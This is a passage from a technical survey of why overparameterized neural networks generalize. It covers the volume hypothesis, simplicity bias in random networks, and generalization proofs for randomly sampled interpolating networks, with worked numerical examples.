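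Here V is the volume under the initialization distribution, and d is the average factor by which training makes a point in the region more likely than a random draw does. For guess-and-check, d is the same in every region where all the networks fit the data, so only volume matters. For gradient descent, the ratio of the d values contains the optimizer's bias, which local volume estimates don't measure. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour, since that volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour.

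A newer technique removes the restriction to straight lines. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimate the total low-loss volume at each distance from a trained network. In their MNIST experiments, adding label noise made this volume fall more steeply close to the trained network. With heavy noise, the volume then rose again over a range of intermediate distances, which a single figure for local volume would not show. For a simple model, their estimates approached an independent theoretical calculation as the model grew. The estimates still describe only the surroundings of networks that training found.

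Theorists have found a case where the region around an algorithm's solution is unrepresentative of the regions around most solutions. The binary perceptron is a single-layer classifier with weights of +1 or −1 that must satisfy many random constraints. Almost all of its solutions are isolated, which suggests they should be hard to find, yet simple algorithms do find solutions. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021) describes a conjecture that these algorithms find exponentially rare solutions that lie in huge clusters.

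Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that such a cluster exists when there are few constraints per weight, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026), clustered solutions in the standard version of the problem make up at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of all solutions, where n is the number of weights and c is a positive constant. The constraints are random, so there is no underlying rule to generalize. But a search around the algorithm's solution would find many others nearby, while guess-and-check would almost always return a solution with no close neighbours.

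## Why random weights favour simple functions

The leading explanation for why some functions occupy much more weight space than others starts from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting the "parameter-function map". If the map sends a thousand times as many settings to one function as to another, and both fit the training data, guess-and-check is a thousand times as likely to return the more common one.

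### Counting the settings of a small network

A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden ReLU units is small enough that one can count its settings by hand. Each unit has two input weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The network gives the label 1 if the weighted sum of its units' outputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Each unit has 3^4 = 81 settings, so the network has 81 × 81 = 6,561.

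A unit has no effect if its outgoing weight is 0, whatever its other three numbers are, which accounts for 27 settings. It also has no effect if its output is zero for all four possible inputs, which happens with 12 of the 27 combinations of incoming weights and bias. Each of those 12 can have an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, which adds another 24 settings. So if a function doesn't need a particular unit, 51 of that unit's 81 settings leave the function unchanged.

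| Function | Hidden units needed | Settings | Share of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 4,520 | 68.9% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 564 | 8.6% |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 1 | 123 | 1.9% |
| XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |

For the function that is always 0, both units can be spare, and this alone gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 settings. For AND, one unit can compute the function while the other is spare, which gives 2 × 51 = 102 of its 123 settings. XOR needs one unit to detect the first input without the second and another to detect the second without the first, so the units can only be swapped, which gives 2 settings.

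### Random sampling of Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a larger case, a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 labels, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such lists. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights for it up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

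If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. In fact some functions turned up over and over. The function in position r of the frequency ranking had a probability of about

1 / (r × ln 2^128) = 1 / (88.7 × r)

The formula gives the most common function about 1.1 percent of all draws and the thousandth most common about one draw in 89,000. Extending it to every function implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although 10 billion draws can directly confirm only about ten of these. Different weight priors gave nearly the same curve.

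Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by writing each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and applying Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. A repetitive string needs few entries, so it has low complexity. All the frequent functions had low complexity by this measure. The result also held for other measures, such as the number of operations in a function's minimized logical formula.

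They found the same tendency in a convolutional network labelling 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Random weights were most likely to produce labellings in which few images lay close to a differently labelled input. Here they had to estimate the probabilities with a Gaussian process, because no labelling of 1,000 images would come up twice.

### What the probability bound says

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a broad class of input-output maps:

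P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the length in bits of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from describing a function in two parts, first the parameter-function map and the weight prior, then a codeword that picks out the function. An efficient code gives a function with probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function that comes up once in 1,024 draws needs about 10 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the map and the prior. Frequent functions therefore have short descriptions. The argument works only if the map is simple compared with the functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it is, because a short procedure for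 filling in the weights and running the network describes it completely.

A function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, is impossible to compute in general, so researchers use substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv. These detect only some kinds of regularity. Lempel-Ziv would rate the digits of π as highly complex, for example, though a short program can generate them. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a blog post about this research, calls it "extremely misleading" to say that the experiments concern Kolmogorov complexity.

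The bound implies that frequent functions are simple, but a simple function can still be rare. It would hold even for a network that could compute only constant functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a map is biased.

Another comment on the same post gives a small counterexample to the converse. The network has two inputs, no hidden layer, and two weights and a bias drawn uniformly from a cube. The function that is always 1 has 13/48 of the volume, OR has 2/48, and AND has 1/48. XOR is hardly more difficult to describe than AND, but no straight line separates its labels, so it has no volume and guess-and-check can never fit it with this network.

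The volume hypothesis depends on the missing direction, because random interpolators can generalize only if the true rule, or something close to it, has a large volume. A short description does not guarantee a large volume.

### Which architectures produce simple functions

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested which design choices make random networks compute simple functions. They drew random weights for small networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a grayscale image. They broke the image down into waves and calculated the average frequency, which is low for a smooth image and high for a noisy one. Two other measures, based on polynomials and Lempel-Ziv compression, gave closely matching results.

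Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. When Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales each layer's signals to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Gating, in which the network multiplies some of its signals together, made functions more complex. Width had no effect on complexity, consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that the acceptance probability stays about the same as networks widen.

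Teney and colleagues also built an architecture that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies. Its random weights don't favour low frequencies or any others, so a typical random network produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but Teney and colleagues describe the result as practically useless. The optimizer's implicit bias evidently can't make up for an architecture with no bias towards simplicity.

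They then used this architecture to repeat the random-sampling experiment of Chiang and colleagues. The original result held with a different loss function but not with this architecture. This is more direct evidence than the complexity measurements, because it shows that random interpolators generalize only when the architecture has a suitable bias.

Teney and colleagues overstate the case when they write that random networks implement simple functions, "which generalize as long as they fit the training data". Peleg and Hein's random interpolators were also ReLU networks, but with 16 training images they did much worse than networks trained with SGD. Many simple functions fit 16 images, and some generalize much better than others.

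The same components matter in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, giving each copy new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and swapping the activation function changed their complexity much as it had in the small networks. But the copies had not been fitted to any data, so the result doesn't show how well a transformer found by guess-and-check would generalize.

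### Changing the weight prior

Most of this evidence is correlational. Ordinary networks favour simple functions and generalize well on tasks with simple rules, but another property of the networks could explain the generalization. A stronger test would weaken the simplicity bias without changing the architecture, then check whether generalization gets worse. ReLU networks are unsuitable for this test because changing the weight prior barely affects their simplicity bias.

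Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks instead in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drawing the weights from a Gaussian distribution and varying its standard deviation, σ. When σ is large, a tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Random networks then produce complex functions much more often.

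The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Mingard and colleagues trained them on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size. On simple targets, networks with σ = 8 generalized much worse than networks with σ = 1. They tended to learn functions more complex than the target, whereas those with σ = 1 usually learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

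Even with σ = 8, random weights favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions would come up about once in 30 trillion draws.

A bias this large can still be too weak because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the chance of drawing any function with complexity K is proportional to

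2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and random weights produce every level of complexity equally often. When α is 0.8, functions with complexity 120 are together about a million times as likely as functions with complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution for σ = 1 and one heavily tilted towards complex functions for σ = 8.

They also tried discarding every learned function whose complexity exceeded a limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a method that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. It made little difference for networks with σ = 1, because they rarely learned the more complex functions.

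The prior may not explain the whole effect, because σ also sets the scale of the weights from which SGD starts. Peleg and Hein showed that large starting weights can make SGD generalize worse even when the volumes of the functions hardly change. Large starting weights could therefore cause some of the damage at σ = 8.

A further calculation by Mingard and colleagues makes it less likely that the poor results at σ = 8 came mostly from SGD getting stuck. Without using any gradient training, they predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training set. The predictions reproduced the main trends for both values of σ, for several targets and training-set sizes.

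Larger networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalized worse as σ increased. Mingard and colleagues could not repeat the calculation at that scale, so the image results are weaker evidence that the prior is responsible.

They try to explain only why overparameterized networks generalize at all, which they treat as a separate question from how to improve a network that already generalizes fairly well. The gap between random interpolators and SGD belongs to the second question. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise consider the parameter-function map the main reason for generalization but allow that SGD may add a useful bias. They noticed that the variance of the weights after SGD was about a tenth of what their Gaussian model assumed, and that using the smaller value made their error predictions much worse.

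### Complex and random targets

Simplicity bias does not help when the target is a random function. The labels outside the training set are independent coin tosses, so no method can be expected to get more than half right. Valle Pérez and colleagues confirmed this with their Boolean network, which did no better than guessing on random targets. More generally, all learning methods have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target (the "no free lunch" theorems).

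Random labels also make guess-and-check slower. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the acceptance probability for training sets of 10,000 images and found that it fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomized more of the labels, as the link between the number of guesses needed and accuracy implies.

Simplicity bias can do harm when the target has a regular pattern that the architecture doesn't favour. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up several whole numbers, divide the total by M and decide whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. The rule is easy to state, but its label flips back and forth as the total increases, more often when M is smaller. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fit the training data perfectly and failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after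 the researchers increased the scale of the signals entering each unit, which shifts the bias towards higher frequencies.

Whether a rule is simple depends on the architecture. In the parity task that Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio used, the label flips whenever a single input bit changes, yet they solved it by guessing the weights of recurrent networks. A recurrent network can track parity by updating one stored bit at each step, while a network that sees all the inputs at once has to represent the whole alternating pattern.

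The bias can also favour the wrong rule when several rules fit. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit and made the training labels depend equally on the digit and the intensity of the colour. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest at an intermediate level of complexity and fell as the bias towards complex functions grew stronger.

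### The circularity objection

Pakman and colleagues object that using volume as the basic explanation for generalization is circular, and they prefer to start from simplicity bias. Saying that good networks fill most of the volume only restates that random interpolators usually do well on the task, without explaining why. Researchers can, however, measure simplicity bias before they choose a task, by drawing random weights and recording which functions appear.

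If we reverse every label outside the training set, the target becomes the reversed rule with an exception for every training image, which takes much longer to describe than the original target. Simplicity bias therefore predicts that random interpolators will do well on the original task and badly on the reversed one. The volume hypothesis alone doesn't predict this, so we would have to measure their accuracy on both tasks.

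The best reply to the charge of tautology is that the volume hypothesis makes a claim about any given task that could turn out to be false. Peleg and Hein tested the hypothesis by retraining random interpolators, and it failed. The accuracy of typical random interpolators also varies with the data. Pakman and colleagues estimate that, for their base model, typical random interpolators of 600 images score 75.0 percent on digits and 67.3 percent on clothing.

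Simplicity bias explains generalization only if the true labels follow a rule that is simple in the way the architecture favours. The explanation would be circular if researchers called a function simple just because random networks often produce it. Lempel-Ziv complexity and average frequency avoid this because they don't refer to the network, but they capture only part of an architecture's bias. In the remainder task, some activation functions failed even after Teney and colleagues had tuned their complexity, so matching the target's overall complexity was not enough.

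## Proofs that random interpolating networks generalize

If random weights produce the true rule often enough, random interpolators should generalize. Since 2024, theorists have used this idea to prove generalization guarantees that involve no optimizer. Each theorem gives a number of training examples sufficient for low error. This number depends on how likely random weights are to reproduce the rule, and it can be far smaller than the number of weights. Most of the proofs use the same short argument.

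### From the chance of a match to the number of examples

Suppose that a fixed target function labels all the data correctly, and that a randomly drawn network computes exactly this function with probability p. Buzaglo and colleagues start by treating guess-and-check as going in order through a list of random networks that exists before anyone sees the data.

Call a network bad if it mislabels at least a fraction ε of new examples. The chance that a given bad network fits n independent training examples is at most

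(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

The chance that at least one bad network among K fits is at most K times as large, or K × e^(−εn). This is the standard bound for a finite class of functions, and it requires that the K networks do not depend on the training data.

Guess-and-check sets no limit on K in advance. But a network that matches the target fits every possible training set, so the search stops at the first match if it hasn't stopped already. The chance that K draws contain no match is (1 − p)^K, which is at most e^(−pK). If K = ln(1/δ₁)/p, the search therefore ends within K draws with probability at least 1 − δ₁. Adding the two risks gives

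P(the accepted network is bad) ≤ δ₁ + [ln(1/δ₁) / p] × e^(−εn)

To keep the second term below δ₂, one needs

n ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln ln(1/δ₁) + ln(1/δ₂)] / ε

Take p = 10^−9, an error target of 5 percent and a risk of 2.5 percent for each way of failing. The search then ends within 3.7 billion draws, except for the 2.5 percent risk, and

n ≥ (20.7 + 1.3 + 3.7) / 0.05 ≈ 515

If p were 10^−18, the search would take a billion times as long, but the number of examples needed would rise only to about 930. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the number of examples only by changing p. Buzaglo and colleagues state a slightly looser version, n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε, where δ is the total risk. It gives 636 examples for the original case of p = 10^−9.

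The result agrees with the identity that links the number of guesses to accuracy. Matching networks always fit the training data, so the acceptance probability is at least p for a training set of any size. This probability is also the product of the accuracies on successive examples, so those accuracies must approach 1. If one drew a new random interpolator to predict each successive label, with p = 10^−9, the predictions would contain at most ln(10^9), or about 21, mistakes on average over an unlimited sequence.

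Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a statement about volume. With high probability over the choice of training set, bad networks occupy less than a share

δ = 2 × exp(−[εn − ln(1/p)] / 6)

of the volume of networks that fit. With p = 10^−9, ε = 0.05 and 2,000 examples, this share is below 4 in a million. So the volume hypothesis is a theorem whenever p is large enough for the amount of data. The hard part is to show that p is large enough.

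### Random logical formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, finds such a p for Boolean functions of n inputs. Nearly all functions that agree with a small training set do no better than chance on the remaining inputs, so picking uniformly among them would fail. Berchenko argues that this is misleading because in practice people build a function from parts at random instead of picking one from the full list.

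He builds random trees of AND and OR gates, in which each leaf is a randomly chosen input or its negation. His "naive algorithm" is guess-and-check with these trees instead of networks.

Let L be the smallest number of gates that can compute the target. By an earlier theorem about large random trees, the chance p of a match is at least 1/(4 × (8n)^L). So ln(1/p) is at most about L × ln(8n), and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to this bound, even if the random trees contain far more than L gates.

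Berchenko applies this to black-and-white images of 784 pixels with a million training examples. Ignoring constants, he estimates that the naive algorithm avoids overfitting if a tree of roughly 350,000 gates computes the target. The inequality in his proof, which includes the constants, gives a limit of about 79,000 gates for accuracy barely above chance and about 12,000 for 90 percent accuracy. A tree with 12,000 gates can express complicated rules, but nobody knows whether one could recognize digits or animals.

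He concludes that good generalization is "optimizer-independent". The theorem supports part of this, because it describes a learner that generalizes without an optimizer, but it doesn't compare that learner with one that uses an optimizer.

His evidence for neural networks is more limited. He argues that gradient descent and guess-and-check lead to the same distribution over functions in infinitely wide networks, but Peleg and Hein's objection to infinite width applies here too. For narrow ReLU networks without bias terms, he shows that adding layers eventually makes a random network output zero for every input, because each layer has some chance of producing only zeros, and every later layer then does the same. A constant function is simple, but it can't fit a training set with two different labels.

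Berchenko also studies deep networks that do fit their data. Under strong conditions, such a network gives a new input the same output as one of the training examples. The more similar an example is to the new input, the more likely the network is to give that example's output. The conditions include fewer training examples than input dimensions, training inputs at right angles to one another, and many early layers that act linearly.

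Berchenko conjectures that SGD "merely changes the weights greedily to find the closest solution", and acknowledges that his theorems do not cover standard optimizers. Peleg and Hein's retraining experiment counts against the conjecture, because SGD greatly improved networks that already fitted the training images.

### Narrow teachers and wide students

Buzaglo and colleagues obtain a lower bound on p for neural networks by counting. They assume that a small network, the teacher, produced the labels. Guess-and-check draws the weights of a student network with the same number of layers but more units in each. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. The activation function must map zero to zero, as ReLU does.

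The count of student settings that reproduce the teacher goes as follows.

1. In each layer of the student, choose as many units as the teacher has there, and give them the teacher's weights and biases.
2. Set every weight that leads from a surplus unit into one of these chosen units to zero. The surplus units can then compute anything without affecting the output.
3. Leave all the weights and biases of the surplus units' own inputs free.
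4. Count the numbers that steps 1 and 2 fixed, and call the total F. Each has a chance of 1/Q of coming out right, so p is at least Q^(−F).

If layer l has d*_l units in the teacher and d_l in the student, then

F = Σ (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l)

where the sum runs over the layers and d_0 is the number of inputs. The full student has d_l × d_(l−1) weights in each layer, apart from biases, so the count replaces one of the two student widths with a teacher width.

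Buzaglo and colleagues get a better result when each unit also has a scale factor that multiplies its weighted input, as in some common normalization methods. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero switches the whole unit off and frees all its other weights. The count becomes

F = Σ (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2 × d_l)

As a numerical example, we can take a teacher and a student that each have 100 inputs, one output and two hidden layers, with 10 units per hidden layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each weight has 16 possible values, and we require an error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

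| What the bound counts | Count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights of the ordinary student | 1,103,001 | about 61 million |
| Fixed numbers in the ordinary student | 12,021 | about 667,000 |
| Fixed numbers in the student with scale factors | 5,112 | about 284,000 |
| All the weights of the teacher | 1,131 | about 63,000 |

The bottom row applies to someone who knows the teacher's architecture and searches only within it. Guess-and-check on the ordinary student needs about eleven times as many examples by this bound, though the student has almost a thousand times as many weights. Doubling the width of the student's hidden layers to 2,000 units almost quadruples its weights, while the number of examples needed rises from 667,000 to about 1.3 million.

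The guaranteed p here is only 16^(−12,021), or about 10^(−14,475), so no one could ever carry out the search. The theorem concerns how well the accepted network would predict, which depends only on the logarithm of p.

Fewer examples are enough because many different settings of the weights can describe the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with random strings of bits, which a machine reads only as far as an "end" marker. If a function has a 20-bit description including the marker, a random string of 1,000 bits describes it with probability at least 2^(−20), because the other 980 bits can be anything. If every function had exactly one description, simple functions would be no more likely than others, and the number of examples needed would depend on the size of the student. The guarantee therefore depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions.

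### Continuous weights

The counting argument fails when weights can take any real value, because an exact copy of the teacher then has zero volume. Buzaglo and colleagues handle continuous weights only for two-layer networks, and only if the training data lie at least a minimum distance from the teacher's internal boundaries. When they tried Gaussian inputs, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantized weights.

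Madhow and Wang extend the result to ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. The small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D. They mainly treat tasks with numerical outputs. A network interpolates if its output on every training example is within a tolerance τ of the label, and its error is the probability that its output on a new input is off by more than τ.

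The proof "lifts" the small network into the large one. In each layer, w units approximate the small network, with each of their weights anywhere in a short interval around its original value. The remaining units have biases close to −M and very small weights from the first w units, so their ReLU outputs are zero. The weights leading out of these remaining units can therefore take any value. Together these settings have positive volume, and with any of them the large network computes nearly the same function as the small one.

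The intervals must be short enough for the errors to stay small as they pass through the layers. In the worst case, the errors grow exponentially with the small network's depth d, so the logarithm of the required interval length is proportional to d. Madhow and Wang note that some deep networks are much more stable, and their bound is better for these networks.

They then compare volumes directly, without going through the list of draws. The expected volume of bad interpolating networks is at most e^(−εn), while the interpolating networks as a whole have a volume of at least p. The chance of accepting a bad network is therefore at most

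e^(−εn) / p

For p = 10^−9, a 5 percent error and a total risk of 5 percent, this requires 475 examples, slightly fewer than the list argument does. For lifted networks, it gives an error of order

w × d × W × D / n

up to logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The large network has about W²D weights. Its VC dimension, the classical measure of capacity, is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, this is roughly the number of weights times the depth, or W²D². A classical bound is therefore of order W²D²/n, and the new bound is wd/(WD) times that. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3 and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the new bound is about 1/333 of the classical one. The improvement disappears if the smallest adequate network is almost as large as the large network.

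The bound holds for every small network that reproduces the target closely enough, so we can use the best result without knowing which network gives it. Madhow and Wang see this as a reason to overparameterize. When nobody knows the size of the smallest network that would do, the penalty for choosing one that is too large is relatively small, though it still grows in proportion to W.

### When the error is exactly zero

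Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi prove a much stronger conclusion in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. Under their assumptions, a random interpolator has exactly zero error, with probability 1, once the number of examples reaches

(dimension of weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weight settings) + 1

A weight setting is correct if it gives the same output as the teacher on every input. The dimension of the set of correct weight settings is the number of independent directions in which one can move within it.

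Suppose the student computes a × b × x and the teacher computes 6x. The weight space is a plane, and the correct settings form the curve ab = 6. The formula gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so two training examples are enough. Here one example with x ≠ 0 already suffices, because it forces ab to equal 6.

In general, each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. The equation removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong settings that still fit the examples, but it removes none of the correct settings. Eventually the wrong settings have a lower dimension than the correct ones. They then have zero volume relative to the set of all settings that fit, just as a line has no area, so a random draw from that set misses them.

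The theorem requires noiseless labels, a student that can reproduce the teacher exactly, and inputs with a continuous distribution. Both networks must also be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Sigmoid and tanh units meet this condition, but ReLU units do not because of their kink at zero.

For the 1,000-unit student in the earlier table, with an analytic activation function, the formula gives at most 12,022 examples. This is one more than the count of fixed numbers, because Yoshida and colleagues use the same construction of teacher weights and zeros. Buzaglo and colleagues' bound requires 667,000 examples for an error of 5 percent, largely because a binary label carries at most one bit, while an exact real number can determine a weight completely.

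Guess-and-check can't find exact fits to numerical labels, so Yoshida and colleagues also bound the error for weights within a small distance η of an exact fit. With probability close to 1, the error is at most (qη)², where q measures how fast the outputs change with the weights.

Their guess-and-check experiment used deep linear networks, which stack layers without activation functions between them. For these networks, the theorem requires at most one more example than the teacher has weights, regardless of the student's size. The students had two, four or six layers, and all three had low test loss by the time the training set reached the predicted size. This supports the prediction that a larger student doesn't need more data. However, deep linear networks can compute only linear functions, and the experiment accepted students based on their training loss instead of how close their weights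 were to weights that fit the data exactly.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested LeNet on MNIST. Guess-and-check was too slow, so they trained 2,000 networks with Adam, which does not sample interpolators at random. They report similar results with a search method that uses no gradients. They estimated the dimension of the correct settings from another 30,000 trained networks. If this estimate is too low, the predicted number of examples is too high and the test becomes easier to pass. The LeNet result is therefore weak evidence for the theorem.

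### Noisy labels

All the arguments so far assume that the matching network fits the training set. One wrong label breaks this assumption, because the true rule no longer fits the data, and every interpolating network must differ from the rule on the mislabeled example.

Exceptions are expensive in volume. Suppose that a random 10 percent of binary labels are wrong. There are about e^(0.325n) ways to choose which tenth of n labels to flip. Even if random networks covered these patterns evenly, only a share of about p × e^(−0.325n) would follow the rule with the right exceptions. A network that disagrees with a fraction q of new noisy labels fits the training set with probability (1 − q)^n. The volume argument can therefore exclude only networks with

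q > 1 − e^(−0.325) ≈ 0.28

The true rule disagrees with 10 percent of the noisy labels. A disagreement of 28 percent corresponds to an error of about 22 percent against the correct labels, and more data doesn't lower that error.

In tempered overfitting, the error stays above the best possible level but below chance. Harel, Hoza and colleagues prove in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) that networks with binary weights overfit this way on noisy two-class data. Their result covers both the smallest network that fits the data and a random one that fits.

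Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and a more hostile kind of noise. After seeing all the inputs, an adversary may change any m of the n labels by a bounded amount. The random interpolator must fit the changed labels, but its error still counts against the original function. They bound this error by a quantity of order

W × (wD + m) × d / n

up to logarithms. If the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the training set, the error still falls to zero in the limit.

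To prove this, they construct a small network that fits both the rule and the exceptions. For each corrupted example, four ReLU units form a narrow bump along one input coordinate, which changes the output at that example without changing it at the others. Spreading the bumps over the layers keeps the network narrow. With 100 corrupted labels, ten layers and one output, the extra part needs a width of 44. Madhow and Wang use this construction only to show that enough volume exists, and do not claim that random interpolators contain such bumps.

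When a constant fraction of the labels is corrupt, the error bound has a floor of about W times that fraction. For a network 1,000 units wide, 1 percent of corrupted labels gives a floor of 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. To bring the floor below 1, the fraction would have to be below 1 in 1,000, even without the logarithmic terms. Madhow and Wang also point out that, for a fixed noise rate, their bound eventually grows with the logarithm of n.

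### Whether real tasks have small teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues observe that no network has zero test error even on MNIST, so the size of a perfect teacher is unknown. They instead calculate how small one would have to be for their bound to match real results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. To match the error of about 30 percent that the image classifier ResNet18 has on ImageNet, a perfect teacher would have to exist with only one eighth as many channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) in each layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet50's error of 25 percent, the teacher could have only one twentieth as many channels as ResNet50, or about 159,000 weights.

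Networks of that size can compute complicated functions, so the requirement isn't absurd. But failing to train such a teacher would not show that none exists, since small networks are hard to optimize. The calculation also applies a theorem about two classes to ImageNet, which has many.

Requiring the teacher to be narrow can be a serious restriction in a fully connected network. If the teacher's first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs, its output cannot depend on some combinations of the inputs. Convolutional networks largely avoid this problem because a colour image has only three input channels.

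The teacher sometimes only needs to approximate the target rule. Madhow and Wang prove that the small network may be wrong on a fraction of inputs, which adds about W times that fraction to the error bound. Their result covers a rule that jumps from 0 to 1 at a straight boundary, which no continuous network can reproduce everywhere. A network with two ReLU units can replace the jump with a steep ramp, and random interpolators then learn the rule with an error of order WD/n. Buzaglo and colleagues can also adapt their proof to a teacher that makes training errors, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

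For photographs, the existence of a small teacher therefore remains an assumption. Yoshida and colleagues say their theorem supports the view that model structure alone explains generalization. But the theorem assumes that a teacher inside the student produced the labels, which is a claim about the data. Random labels would violate this assumption in practice, even with the same architecture and weight prior.

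### How loose the bounds are

The guarantees can be much weaker than the measured accuracy, as Peleg and Hein's results show. Their smallest LeNet has 269 weights. Suppose, generously, that one setting of these weights labels every 0 and 7 correctly, and that each weight has only four possible values. The probability of drawing that setting is 4^(−269), or about 10^(−162). The volume comparison would then need around 2,000 images to guarantee 82.8 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. In the experiments, random interpolators averaged that accuracy with 16 images.

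Much of this gap arises because p includes only networks that match the target everywhere. A random interpolator can reach 83 percent accuracy without an exact match, and there may be vastly more networks with that accuracy than perfect ones. Counting the exact matches more carefully would help very little. In the example with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, any 10 units in each layer can reproduce the teacher's units, in any order. Including all these choices multiplies the probability by about 10^60, which only raises it from 10^(−14,475) to about 10^(−14,415).

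The constants and logarithms behind Madhow and Wang's bound also increase the number of examples it requires. If the earlier case (w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10) has ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of one millionth, the term that they abbreviate to d is about 118 instead of 3. Even if the remaining constant were 1, the bound would require more than 200 million examples for an error of 5 percent, in a network with about 9 million weights.

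The method does give competitive rates for some classes of functions, such as those that an infinitely wide ReLU layer with limited total weight can represent. For that class, with the width of the large network held fixed, the error falls with n as fast as in the best known results for noiseless data, up to logarithms. For functions that are merely smooth, the bound on the average error falls slowly in high dimensions. With ten inputs and two orders of smoothness, it falls as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data.

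The bounds for ordinary nonlinear networks also get worse as the student gets wider, whereas Peleg and Hein found that the accuracy of random interpolators stayed about the same. An upper bound that rises with width doesn't show that the error rises too. But Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check fails in some very wide networks.

### Random sampling and gradient descent

An upper bound on the error of random interpolators leaves open whether gradient descent does better. For example, a theorem that guaranteed an error below 20 percent for random sampling would be consistent with Peleg and Hein's results on 0 and 7, where SGD did much better than random sampling. A proof that the optimizer adds nothing would have to show that SGD's error can't fall much below that of random sampling, and none of these theorems addresses SGD's error.

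The proofs also don't guarantee that gradient descent does as well as random sampling. As Buzaglo and colleagues note, an algorithm generalizes badly only if it has a substantial chance of landing in the small volume of bad interpolating networks. Suppose that 4 in a million of the interpolating networks found by guess-and-check are bad. If training is at most 1,000 times as likely as guess-and-check to land in any given set of interpolating networks, it has at most a 0.4 percent chance of producing a bad one.

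Nobody has established such a limit for SGD, and the factor may be very large, since SGD regularly reaches networks that are rare among random interpolators. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest studying random interpolators that also satisfy the known biases of SGD, such as its tendency toward large margins.

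## Width and depth in theory and experiment

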